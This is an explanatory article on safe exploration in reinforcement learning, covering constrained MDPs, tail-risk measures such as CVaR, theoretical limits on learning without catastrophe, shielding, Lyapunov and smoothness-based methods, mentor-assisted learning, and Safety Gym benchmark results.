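# Safe exploration: how a learning agent can avoid catastrophic and irreversible mistakes

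## The problem and how it is stated formally

Safe exploration is the problem of letting an agent learn by trial and error without making catastrophic or irreversible mistakes. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) acts in an environment, receives a number (the reward) after each action, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that earns more reward. The method suits tasks where people can judge a result more easily than they can write down how to get it. Most of its early successes, such as those in Go and StarCraft, came in games and simulators, where a bad move hurts nobody. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of simulated test environments, describes a case where mistakes could hurt people, a robot arm learning to assemble widgets in a factory. At first the arm may flail at random, and people may be working beside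 it. A barrier would protect them, but it is no solution for an agent that has to work among people or on equipment they depend on.

The usual mathematical model of such an environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each possible next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy is the agent's rule for picking an action in each state, and an episode is one run from a starting state to a stopping point. If the agent knew all the probabilities and rewards, it could compute the best policy. It doesn't know them, so it has to explore, which means taking actions that do not look best now in order to learn about the environment.

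Two standard exploration methods, epsilon-greedy and R-max, contain no term for danger. Epsilon-greedy exploration takes the best-looking action most of the time and a random one with some small probability ε. If a robot at a ledge has ten possible actions, one of which drives it over, and ε is 5%, random choice alone will send it over about once in every 200 steps it spends there. This continues even after the robot has learned what happens when it goes over, because the random choice ignores what it has learned. R-max explores optimistically, adding a bonus to every action whose results the agent does not yet know well. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) describes this bonus as equal to the largest reward possible anywhere in the MDP, so an untried step over the ledge earns the same bonus as an untried corridor. More sophisticated exploration can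 be worse, because an agent that follows one bad plan for a hundred steps may get further into trouble than one that moves at random.

Proofs that exploration algorithms learn efficiently mostly assume that the environment is ergodic, meaning that the agent can reach every state from every other, so no mistake is permanent. Moldovan and Abbeel object that researchers present this assumption as a harmless technicality, although most physical systems violate it. A crashed helicopter, for example, cannot take off again. They describe how a novice pilot of a model helicopter lifts it barely off the ground, puts it straight back down, and for a while stays low enough to land safely even if the power is cut. Exploration algorithms of the time had no mechanism for producing this caution.

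An irreversible action, one after which the earlier state cannot be restored, need not lead to a catastrophe, an outcome so bad that no later good behaviour makes up for it. Many useful actions, such as frying an egg, are irreversible.

### The 2016 statement of the problem

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists safe exploration as one of five research problems about accidents in machine learning. In this problem, the objective may be correct, but the agent causes harm because it does not yet know enough to pursue it well. The paper distinguishes this from accidents that happen because the designer specified the wrong objective. Its running example is an office-cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but should not try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. A large penalty for doing so would not prevent the first attempt if the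 robot had not yet learned that the penalty exists.

The paper acknowledges that engineers already had a practical answer, which is to hard-code rules against particular failures. The designers of a learning helicopter, for example, can add a rule that, when the helicopter comes too close to the ground, overrides the policy and spins the propellers to gain height. This works well if only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them beforehand. But an agent that runs a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation can fail in many ways, and hard-coded rules won't cover the ones nobody thought of.

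Yet avoiding danger often takes little knowledge. Amodei and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to learn about tigers and can buy either a tiger or a book about tigers. A tiny bit of prior knowledge is enough to tell which is safer. This is encouraging, but the safe choice still depends on what the learner knew before it started exploring, and an agent with no prior knowledge would have no reason to pick the book.

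The paper sorts existing research into six routes:

- Change what the agent optimises, from expected reward to a criterion that gives more weight to rare disasters, such as worst-case performance or the probability of a very bad result.
- Train on demonstrations by an expert, so that the agent needs little exploration or strays only a limited distance from what the expert did.
- Explore in a simulator first, then act more conservatively in the real world.
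- Bound the exploration to a region where even the worst action does limited or recoverable harm, as with a quadcopter flying high enough for a rescue.
- Use a trusted policy together with a model of the environment, and allow only actions from which the trusted policy could recover. A dive is fine as long as there is time to pull out of it.
- Check risky actions with a human.

Amodei and colleagues acknowledged that an exploring agent may need to try too many things, or act too fast, for a person to oversee it, so it would have to judge for itself which actions are worth asking about. They also had doubts about simulators, since none captures every complex situation. They proposed a suite of toy environments full of avoidable catastrophes on which researchers could test their methods, but warned that agents might memorise those particular catastrophes.

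### Constraints against penalties

Before anyone can compare methods, they have to agree on what counts as safe. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed that the field standardise on the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, a model that Eitan Altman had set out in a 1999 book. A CMDP adds two things to an MDP: a cost, which is a number separate from the reward that records unsafe behaviour at each step, and a limit d. In the version Ray and colleagues used, the task is to find the policy π that will

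maximise E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T]

subject to E[c₀ + c₁ + … + c_T] ≤ d

where r and c are the reward and the cost at each step up to the last step T, and E is the average over the episodes that π produces. In their environments a step costs 1 if the agent does something unsafe and 0 otherwise, so d = 25 allows an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode. A CMDP can also carry several costs, each with its own limit.

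Instead of imposing a constraint, a designer can subtract a penalty from the reward, so that the agent maximises r − λc for some fixed number λ. OpenAI illustrates the difference with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine is fixed and the fare is high enough, the car does best by driving recklessly and paying the fines. Under a constraint, the designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and the training procedure raises the fine until the car meets it.

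Ray and colleagues give two reasons for preferring the constraint. First, no one can tell which λ will meet a given safety requirement without running the training. If the penalty is too small, the agent will be unsafe, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Second, even a λ that produces a safe final policy doesn't account for what the agent does during training. They also argue that beyond some point, more safety is usually of no use. The limit d specifies that point, whereas a penalty keeps rewarding further improvements in safety.

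Later work has strengthened the first reason. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, a paper on deep learning in general, report a case in which a network had to shed half its parameters. A search over penalty weights took seven full training runs to hit that target, while a constrained method could do it in one. Sometimes no weights work. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and otherwise as much time as possible in a central state between them. Tossing a coin at every choice solves this. But if the designer rewards the three places with fixed weights and one region carries more weight than the other, the agent does best by never visiting the other. If the two regions carry equal weight, a policy that neglects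 one of them can score as well as a policy that splits its time.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, proved a general theorem behind such examples. No single reward of the ordinary kind can rank all policies the way "maximise this, provided that reaches a threshold" ranks them, except in degenerate cases such as a threshold that every policy meets. A reward can still be found that makes any given deterministic policy come out best, but a designer who could write it down would have little need for learning. Skalse and Abate care about the full ranking because real training seldom reaches the best policy, so the reward must also rank mediocre policies correctly.

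Constraints have drawbacks too. They are commonly enforced with the Lagrangian method, which is OpenAI's adjustable fine. The multiplier λ rises while the average cost exceeds d and falls while it is below. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues showed that this method does not always settle on an optimal policy. In their two-region task, the agent can meet its quotas in the long run only because λ keeps changing, so the latest policy may fail to meet them if the process is stopped. Ramirez and colleagues accept fixed penalties for preferences, as opposed to requirements.

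Researchers in alignment, the problem of making an agent behave as its users intend, raise a deeper objection. They argue that designers are bad at writing reward functions, and a CMDP requires them to write a cost function as well. If the cost function omits a hazard, the agent is free to run into it, so constraints only move the specification problem elsewhere. Ray and colleagues reply that any technique that can learn a reward from human judgements can learn a cost in the same way, so the two research programmes are compatible. They also conjecture that separating what the agent should avoid from what it should do makes the former easier to learn and reuse. For example, a cost for striking a human applies whatever a robot is building, whereas a reward for assembling widgets is of little use in teaching it to assemble doodads.

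The claim about reuse is plausible, but they acknowledge that it is a conjecture, and it does not address the main point of the objection. A learned cost function can miss a hazard that was absent from its data, just as the helicopter's designers can forget to write a rule.

### When the average hides the worst case

The CMDP above has a second weakness, even if the cost function is perfect. Suppose the cost limit is 25 and two policies earn the same reward. Policy A has a cost of 20 in every episode. Policy B has a cost of 0 in 99% of episodes and 1,000 in the other 1%. If an episode lasts 1,000 steps and each unsafe step adds a cost of 1, a cost of 1,000 means that every step of the episode is unsafe.

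| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 20 | 10 |
| Probability of a cost above 25 | 0% | 1% |
| Average cost of the worst 10% of episodes | 20 | 100 |
| Average cost of the worst 5% | 20 | 200 |
| Average cost of the worst 1% | 20 | 1,000 |

B's expected cost is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, so B satisfies the constraint and is safer than A by the CMDP's only safety measure. Using a penalty doesn't fix this, because the expected penalty is 20λ for A and 10λ for B, and raising λ only increases B's advantage. *SteinGate* (2026), a paper on constraints that are sensitive to such rare events, attributes the problem to the expectation itself, which lets a policy balance rare catastrophic failures against many safe runs. This conflicts with the idea of a catastrophe, which later good behaviour is not supposed to make up for.

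Ray and colleagues mention two other kinds of constraint that fit into the same framework, both of which Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, had worked out for MDPs. A chance constraint limits the probability of a bad episode:

P(total cost ≥ C) ≤ δ

This constraint suits cases with a clear failure, such as a collision. With C = 25 and δ = 0.5%, it rejects B. With δ = 5%, it accepts B, and would do so even if each bad episode had a cost of a million, because it limits only how often bad episodes occur.

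Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, does ask. It is the average cost over a chosen worst fraction p of episodes. Chow and colleagues use a definition that, written in terms of p, reads

CVaR = the minimum over ν of ν + E[max(Z − ν, 0)] / p

where Z is the total cost of an episode and ν works as a threshold: the formula takes the average amount by which costs exceed ν and spreads it over the worst fraction. For B and the worst 5%, the minimum falls at ν = 0 and gives 0 + 10 / 0.05 = 200. Direct counting agrees, since the worst 5% consists of 1% of episodes at 1,000 and 4% at zero. The formula looks roundabout, but a simpler definition that people often give, the average of all costs at or above the relevant percentile, breaks down here. B's 95th percentile is zero, every episode costs at least zero, and the answer comes out as 10 again.

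A CVaR limit of 25 on the worst 5% of episodes therefore rejects B and accepts A. Someone still has to choose the fraction, and over the worst 40% of episodes B's CVaR is exactly 25, so B passes again. Someone also has to assign a cost to the disaster. If the episode that costs 1,000 occurred once in 10,000 runs, the CVaR over the worst 5% would be 2, well within the limit. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the 1,000 represents. If it represents a bystander's death, 1,000 is probably too low.

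Trained agents do show this pattern. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, tested five standard algorithms on simulated navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25. They found that costs in the worst 10% of episodes were between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. One algorithm resembled policy B on one task, where its cost averaged 19 across all episodes but 139 in the worst 10%. Every other combination of algorithm and task in their results exceeded the limit even on average.

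Ray and colleagues hold that well-designed cost functions can express a vast range of constraints. They rely on the reward hypothesis, the idea that maximising the expected sum of some reward captures everything people mean by goals. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) showed that the hypothesis holds only for preferences that satisfy five axioms, and they linked one of these, independence, to risk aversion. Someone who prefers A to B because of B's worst episodes is risk-averse in this way, so expected sums of the step-by-step costs alone will not capture what they want.

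### Staying safe while learning

Safety researchers can make the constraint as strict as they like. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven common versions. The strictest require the cost to stay under a limit at every step with probability one, which usually lowers the reward. But a constraint on policies only defines which ones are acceptable, not how the agent can find one without first running unacceptable policies. Ray and colleagues note that the CMDP framework "does not, by itself" describe how to attain exploration that satisfies the constraints.

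Wachi and colleagues divide the algorithms into those that aim for safety once learning has converged and those that also try to guarantee it during training. Among the methods they list that limit expected total cost and learn by acting in the environment, they credit only DOPE with a guarantee during training. Such guarantees are much more common among methods that apply constraints at each step.

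A CVaR limit rules out policy B only if the learner already knows B's costs. A learner with no prior knowledge has to run B to learn them, so it finds out that B is dangerous only when a bad episode has already done the damage. Even after a hundred runs, there is a 37% chance that no bad episode has occurred.

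## What can be proved about learning without catastrophe

No learner that starts without knowledge can be safe in every environment. Suppose an agent has two untried actions, one leading permanently to high reward and the other permanently to low reward. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. Any fixed rule, such as "try the left one first", leads to Hell in some environment, and choosing by coin toss leads there with probability one half.

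Every positive result therefore relies on a further assumption, such as that mistakes are recoverable, that the agent knows something beforehand, or that someone will help it.

### Why trying everything is fatal

One could ask for less, namely that the agent eventually does as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, showed that even this is dangerous. Their agent acts forever without being reset and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The environment can follow any rule that a computer program could compute, so it may change over time and need never repeat a state. The value V of a policy is its expected future reward, discounted and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment and with probability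 1,

V(best policy from here) − V(agent's policy from here) → 0

as time goes on. "From here" matters a great deal. An agent in a trap meets the standard, since the best policy from inside the trap does no better, so the definition does not count falling in as a failure.

The theorem also needs a "No Heaven" assumption, meaning that no course of action in the true environment brings the value arbitrarily close to 1. The agent may receive the maximum reward now and then, but not almost all the time forever. Under this assumption, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. If the event is the agent's destruction, either the agent is destroyed or it reaches a point after which it never has a recognisable opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, since an agent with any real power has the means to destroy itself,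 as even a person with a pen does.

To prove this, suppose the agent gives up on some course of action after 50 attempts. It cannot rule out another computable environment that matches everything it has seen so far, but in which the 51st attempt brings maximum reward forever. In that environment the agent would fall short of the best value by a margin that never shrinks to zero, so it would not be asymptotically optimal. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore keep trying everything in every situation that keeps recurring. If one of those things destroys it with probability at least ε per attempt, its chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows.

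The theorem applies only to agents that rule out no computable environment beforehand. An agent that considers some possibilities too unlikely to be worth testing can avoid the theorem's conclusion, but it loses the optimality guarantee. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions. One always gives a reward of ½. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or 0 forever. A Bayesian agent, which weighs each possibility by its probability, starts with a probability of ½ that the second action never gives a reward, and discounts the future by a factor of 0.9 per step. Testing the second action at the start is worth 0.5875, against 0.5 for never testing it. After a failed test at step 100, the probability of "never" is 102/103, and another test is worth at most about 0.455. The agent therefore stops exploring, possibly just before the second action would begin to give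 a reward. Whether such an agent stops in time to avoid a real danger depends entirely on the beliefs it started with.

### A way back

Moldovan and Abbeel require the agent to explore only in ways that probably leave it a way home. A policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy for which

E[probability of reaching home from the state at time T] ≥ δ

where T is a random time at which someone recalls the agent, and the average E covers both the agent's possible paths and its beliefs about the environment. A helicopter that flies only 0.98-safe policies can land safely with probability 98% whenever the experiment ends. The same return policy has to serve for every environment the agent considers possible. Otherwise it could enter a room with two exits, one of them deadly, on the grounds that a way out certainly exists.

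Moldovan and Abbeel proved that deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in all cases. They instead use a stricter test that runs quickly. It replaces the many possible environments with their average and subtracts a penalty for every move whose outcome is uncertain. Any policy that passes is δ-safe, but the test also rejects some δ-safe policies. In their grid worlds, the penalty was twice as large as necessary.

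Caution made exploration more productive in a simulation of a rover on a 2 km by 1 km patch of Mars. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only 5 degrees, and the ordinary explorer promptly got stuck in a crater. At δ = 0.98, the safe explorer reduced its uncertainty about the terrain, measured by entropy, by more than twice as much as the ordinary explorer. Using the average environment without the penalty did as badly as using no safety constraint.

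The 98% figure is only as accurate as the agent's beliefs. If the rover is confident that a crater wall slopes at 4 degrees and it actually slopes at 8, the certified route home does not exist.

A more basic objection is that the criterion forbids good irreversible actions as well as bad ones. An agent that must always be able to return home will avoid Heaven as firmly as Hell, because it can't return from either. Whether an agent has returned also depends on what the state records. If it records only the rover's position, a rover that smashes its camera and drives back has returned, but if it records everything, burning a litre of fuel makes return impossible. Someone has to decide which changes matter, because the mathematics doesn't determine this.

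### A known model of the danger

If engineers already know how the danger works, the agent doesn't have to discover it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes how to compute a shield, which blocks or replaces actions that could lead to a violation of a stated safety rule. The computation needs the rule and a simplified model listing what the environment might do after each action, but no probabilities or rewards. It treats the environment as an opponent that always picks the worst outcome on the list, and works backwards from violations to find every state in which the opponent can force one.

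For example, a robot moves along a corridor with a ledge at cell 10 and ice on cell 9 that slides it forward whatever it does. The robot can stay put, step back, walk forward one cell, or run, which covers one or two cells. Reaching cell 10 is the violation. Cell 9 is lost too, because every action there ends at cell 10. At cell 8 the robot can still stay put or step back, so the cell is not lost, but the shield blocks walking and running because either could put the robot on the ice. At cell 7 the shield allows walking but blocks running, which might reach cell 9. At cell 6 the shield allows every action, because even a run gets no further than cell 8. Another pass adds no more lost cells, so the computation stops.

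A simple rule against stepping off the ledge would take effect only at cell 9, which is too late. Alshiekh and colleagues make the same point with a 100-litre water tank that takes in up to 2 litres per second while its valve is open. The valve must stay open for at least three seconds at a time, so the shield prevents the agent from opening it when the level is above 93 litres.

If the model is right, the agent never breaks the rule, from the first step of training onwards and whatever learning algorithm it uses. Alshiekh and colleagues also proved that the shield blocks an action only if it could lead to a violation in some environment that fits the model. One drawback is that the shield has to stay on after training, because the agent may never learn to avoid bad actions if the shield keeps replacing them with good ones.

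The shield's guarantee holds only while the environment behaves as the model allows. Suppose cell 8 is also icy, but the engineers left this out of the model. The shield lets the robot walk from cell 7 to cell 8, and the robot slides to cell 9 and over the ledge. The proof does not cover this case, because the construction counts any behaviour outside the model as a win for the agent and guarantees nothing afterwards. The engineers could guard against such omissions by assuming that any cell might be icy, but then every cell is lost and the robot has no safe move.

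Treating the environment as an opponent also gives a one-in-a-billion slip the same weight as a certain one. Researchers are still working on shields that instead guarantee safety with a given probability, as in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026).

### Smoothness and a safe start

Often nobody can list the dangers, but places close together tend to be about equally dangerous. An agent that starts somewhere safe can therefore measure how safe its surroundings are and work outwards. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) introduced an algorithm that does this. It keeps Moldovan and Abbeel's requirement that the agent have a way back, but needs less computation.

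Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, extended the idea to systems that move continuously. They start with a rough model of the system's dynamics and a policy that works in a small region. They call a state safe if the current policy will bring the system back from it to a target, such as an upright pendulum. They certify a region with a Lyapunov function, a quantity like energy that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If the function falls at every step from every state in the region, the system cannot leave and must eventually settle at the target. Because the model is inexact, the function has to fall even in the worst case within the model's margin of error. Data from inside the region shrink that margin, which allows the region to grow. In a simulation, their algorithm improved a neural network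 policy for balancing a pendulum without ever letting the pendulum fall.

Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, use a simpler rule. Their agent knows where each move leads but not which states are safe. A state is safe if its safety value is at least h, and the agent's noisy measurements give it a lower bound l(s′) on the value at a state s′. The safety value changes by at most L per unit of distance. The agent certifies a new state s if some s′ in its safe set (the states it has certified so far) satisfies

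l(s′) − L · distance(s, s′) ≥ h

and if it can also reach s safely and get back. With l = 1, L = 2 and h = 0, it can certify states up to 0.5 away. The proof goes one certified state at a time. The starting states are safe by assumption, and if s′ is safe and its lower bound is correct, the value at s cannot be below h. The agent therefore never enters an unsafe state as long as all its bounds hold, which they do with a probability that the designer chooses.

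All this depends on L. If the true L is 4, the radius should have been 0.25. At a distance of 0.5, the true safety value could be as low as −1, and the agent would still treat that state as safe and go there. But assuming a very large L can prevent exploration. With L = 20, the radius shrinks to 0.05, and if neighbouring states are further apart than that, the agent never leaves its starting set.

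Murali and colleagues tested their method in simulation on a 40 × 40 grid of real Martian terrain, where slopes above 29 degrees counted as unsafe. The method explored without a violation in 0.79 seconds. An older method, which also has a safety proof, took 10.73 seconds and had one violation. The paper also reports that the new method certified 1,979 states and the older one 674, but the grid has only 1,600 cells, so the larger figure cannot be a count of distinct cells. The settings, including L = 0.08, came from an earlier experiment on an artificial grid, so the test gives little evidence about whether the operators of a real rover could know L in advance.

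*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) proves that once an agent has the largest zone its current model can certify, the zone can grow only if data from inside it reduce the uncertainty outside. Expanding the zone therefore requires assuming some form of continuity. Growth stops when further data no longer improve the model and the model no longer enlarges the zone. Safe states can still be out of reach then, for example on the far side of a dangerous gap.

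### A mentor

An agent can also learn about a dangerous action without trying it, by asking a mentor, which is a trusted person or policy that can tell it what to do. Cohen and colleagues followed their theorem with an agent called Mentee, which leaves all exploration to its mentor. Mentee hands control to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more from watching, and otherwise takes the action it currently believes is best. They proved that the probability of handing over goes to zero, and that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor. They tested it on a 10 × 10 grid with permanent traps and a mentor that avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed over on about 7% of steps and outperformed both the mentor and three agents that explored for themselves. But Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that only Mentee's exploration is safe. It could still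 generalise badly and walk into a trap while doing what it believes is best.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) makes avoiding catastrophe the goal. The probability of avoiding catastrophe over a whole run is the product of the probabilities of avoiding it at each step, so small risks add up. An agent that is 99.9% safe at every step gets through 1,000 steps with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37, and through 10,000 steps with probability of about 1 in 22,000. The total risk therefore has to fall towards zero as runs get longer, not just the average risk per step.

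They then proved that an agent that rarely asks its mentor for help is, in the worst case, almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. "Rarely" means that the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of steps. Their construction divides the possible situations into many sections. In each section one of two actions is safe and the other slightly risky, and nothing the agent learns in one section helps in another. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. In the at least 9,000 sections where it asks nothing, the agent can only guess, so it takes the risky action on roughly 450,000 steps. If L is 1 in their construction, the average risk on such a step is 1 in 40,000, but the agent's chance of finishing the run without a catastrophe is only about 1 in 77,000.

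Plaut and colleagues obtain a positive result under two assumptions. The first, local generalisation, is that following the mentor's advice from a similar situation adds a risk of at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations. For example, a mentor's judgement of a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should be nearly as good for a 3.1 mm spot. The impossibility result holds even under this assumption, so they also assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class simple enough for standard algorithms to learn. Their agent uses such an algorithm to predict what the mentor would do, and asks the mentor for help when the situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the predicted action. The algorithm limits the number of mistakes and asking limits the risk each one adds, so the total added risk goes to zero as runs get longer.

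That result covered only safety. In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues extended it to earning reward in MDPs with irreversible actions, infinitely many states and no resets. They measure regret, which is how much less total reward the agent earns than a reference policy, here the mentor's. The mentor starts in the same state but follows its own path, so an agent in Hell falls further behind a mentor in Heaven at every step. They proved that both regret and the number of questions can grow more slowly than time. They know of only two earlier regret guarantees for such environments that use outside help, and both assume finitely many states, so the agent could eventually ask about every one.

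The guarantee fails if the agent cannot tell which situations are unfamiliar. If the risk of cancer jumps at exactly 3 mm, a distance measure based on size alone will treat a harmless spot just below that size and a dangerous one just above it as nearly the same. The guarantee is also of little use if the mentor is unsafe, because it ensures only that the agent does about as well as the mentor. In the 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications that have no mentor who is almost always safe.

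Even with a good mentor, the agent may take a very long time to stop needing help. If n numbers describe a situation, the 2025 bound on questions to the mentor over T steps grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Ignoring constants, this is about 32,000 questions in a million steps for n = 1 and about 534,000 for n = 10. These are upper limits, so an agent may need fewer.

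## What simulator experiments measured

The proofs rely on a model of the danger, a safe starting point or a mentor. Most experiments with neural networks do without these and count how often an agent does something unsafe in a simulator.

### Two ways to enforce a limit

The two algorithms that researchers compare most often both try to maximise expected reward while keeping expected cost below a limit d. The Lagrangian method, OpenAI's adjustable fine, solves

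max over θ of [ min over λ ≥ 0 of f(θ) − λ·g(θ) ]

where θ stands for the parameters of the policy, f is its expected reward, and g is its expected cost minus d. If a policy exceeds the limit, g is positive, and raising λ makes the expression as low as one likes. If the policy is within the limit, the lowest value comes from λ = 0 or from g = 0, and only the reward remains. So only policies within the limit can score well. In practice the program alternates between improving the policy under the current λ and updating λ:

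new λ = max(0, λ + α·(average cost − d))

With d = 25 and α = 0.01, an average cost of 125 raises λ by 1, and an average cost of 5 lowers it by 0.2. λ therefore rises only after the agent has behaved unsafely.

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced CPO, an algorithm designed to keep every policy during training within the limit, not just the final one. CPO recalculates the penalty at each update. It uses data from the current policy to estimate how a slightly different policy would change the reward and the cost. It then picks the policy with the highest estimated reward among those that meet the limit and stay within a small distance δ of the current policy. It keeps the change small because data from one policy are of little use for predicting the results of a very different one. If no nearby policy meets the limit, CPO ignores the reward and takes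 the step that most reduces the cost.

Achiam and colleagues proved that the expected cost after such an update is at most

d + √(2δ)·γ·ε / (1 − γ)²

where γ is the discount factor and ε is the largest expected change in future cost, in any state, from choosing one action by the new policy instead of the old one. This bound can be very loose. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the added term is about 1,400ε, so an ε of 0.1 allows a cost of 140 above the limit. An agent that was unsafe at every single step, at a cost of 1 each, would have a discounted cost of only 100.

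The case for CPO therefore rests on experiments, and the first ones supported it. Simulated robots had to run in a circle without leaving a narrow zone, or collect apples without touching bombs. CPO kept the cost close to the limit, while the Lagrangian method usually met the limit by the end of training but exceeded it along the way. In one task, a four-legged robot trained with the Lagrangian method stayed roughly within the limit until it learned to run at around the 350th update. Its cost then rose faster than the method could adjust λ.

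### Safety Gym

Two years later, Ray and colleagues tested both methods on the harder tasks of Safety Gym. It has three simulated robots: Point, which turns and drives on a flat surface; Car, which steers with two independent wheels; and Doggo, which walks on four legs. Each robot has three tasks: reaching a goal, pressing the highlighted button, and pushing a box to a goal. Depending on the task, the robot must avoid hazardous areas of the floor, fragile vases, pillars, the wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. Each combination of robot and task comes in two versions, one with some dangers and one with many, which makes 18 constrained environments. The simulator rearranges the layout for each episode, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a route.

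Each episode lasted 1,000 steps, and the limit was an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode. Ray and colleagues trained each algorithm three times in each environment, using a different random seed each time. For comparison they used PPO and TRPO, two standard algorithms that ignore the cost, and they also added the Lagrangian method to each. The table gives averages over the 18 environments, scaled so that PPO scores 1. "Violation" is the amount by which the average cost of an episode exceeds 25.

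| Algorithm | Return (total reward) | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

The Lagrangian methods came close to meeting the limit but lost between two thirds and three quarters of the reward. CPO kept most of the reward, but most of the violation remained. This contradicts the 2017 result, and OpenAI called the Lagrangian methods "surprisingly better than CPO". Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's failure to approximation errors and infer that their environments are harder than the earlier ones. They also left out a learned predictor of failures used in the 2017 version, though CPO had nearly met the limit without it in 2017. Joshua Achiam, the lead author of the CPO paper, also co-wrote the Safety Gym paper, so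 hostility to CPO is unlikely to explain the result.

CPO did better in later results. *PIGDreamer* (2025) includes scores from a newer software library, again with a cost limit of 25. On two tasks, CPO had average costs of 28.2 and 29.8, compared with 26.2 and 26.3 for TRPO-Lagrangian. Two tasks are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that part of the 2019 gap came from the implementation or the tuning, which Ray and colleagues did by hand.

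All three constrained algorithms failed with the Doggo robot. Unconstrained PPO learned to make it walk and do the tasks, but PPO-Lagrangian earned none of PPO's reward and TRPO-Lagrangian earned about 5% of it. A robot that makes so little progress can easily stay within the cost limit. CPO earned 55% of PPO's reward but exceeded the limit by slightly more than PPO did.

The last column of the table gives the cost rate, which is the total cost over training divided by the number of steps. Meeting the limit on average during training means a cost rate of 25/1,000, or 0.025. Point and Car trained for 10 million steps, so a run that exactly meets this standard contains 250,000 unsafe steps. Doggo trained for 100 million, so its run would contain 2.5 million. Because the rate is an average, an agent can far exceed the limit early in training and still meet the standard by staying below it later.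 Cost rate is therefore a reasonable measure for minor damage but not for catastrophes, which later safe behavior can't undo.

Ray and colleagues explain why such numbers are hard to reduce. The algorithms they tested are model-free, meaning that they adjust the policy directly without learning to predict what actions lead to. They also don't store past experience to replay, so they "must continually experience unsafe events in order to learn about them".

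### Forgetting, and a human who says no

The agent has to keep experiencing unsafe events even after the first few thousand. Lipton, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Deep Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Reinforcement Learning*, showed one way learning can go wrong, even for an agent that replays past experience. In their game Adventure Seeker, a player on a hill earns more reward the higher it stands, but dies if it steps off the top edge. The obvious solution is to go up when low and down when high. A deep Q-network, which estimates the value of each action with a neural network, found this solution quickly. It then kept switching between that policy and one that always goes up, and kept falling off at a constant rate for as long as it trained.

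This happens because once the agent stays away from the edge, falls become a tiny share of the network's training data, and the network forgets them. Its estimates near the edge then drift until they rate going up as good again. A table with a separate entry for each state would avoid this problem but is impractical for large environments.

Lipton and colleagues' remedy, "intrinsic fear", trains a second network to predict whether a catastrophe will follow within a few steps, and subtracts a penalty when one probably will. Half of this network's training examples always come from just before past catastrophes, which keeps those moments in the data. The agents in Adventure Seeker stopped dying within 14 runs. In the Atari game Seaquest, however, intrinsic fear raised the reward but left the death rate about the same. The method also can't help prevent the first catastrophe, since the second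 network needs examples to learn from.

A person can prevent an agent's first catastrophic mistake. In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a human watched an agent play an Atari game for 4.5 hours and replaced every catastrophic action with a safe one. The agent received a penalty for each attempt. A neural network called the Blocker then learned to imitate the human's decisions and took over for the rest of training. The researchers chose which events counted as catastrophes: moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the player's own barriers in Space Invaders, and dying on the first level of Road Runner.

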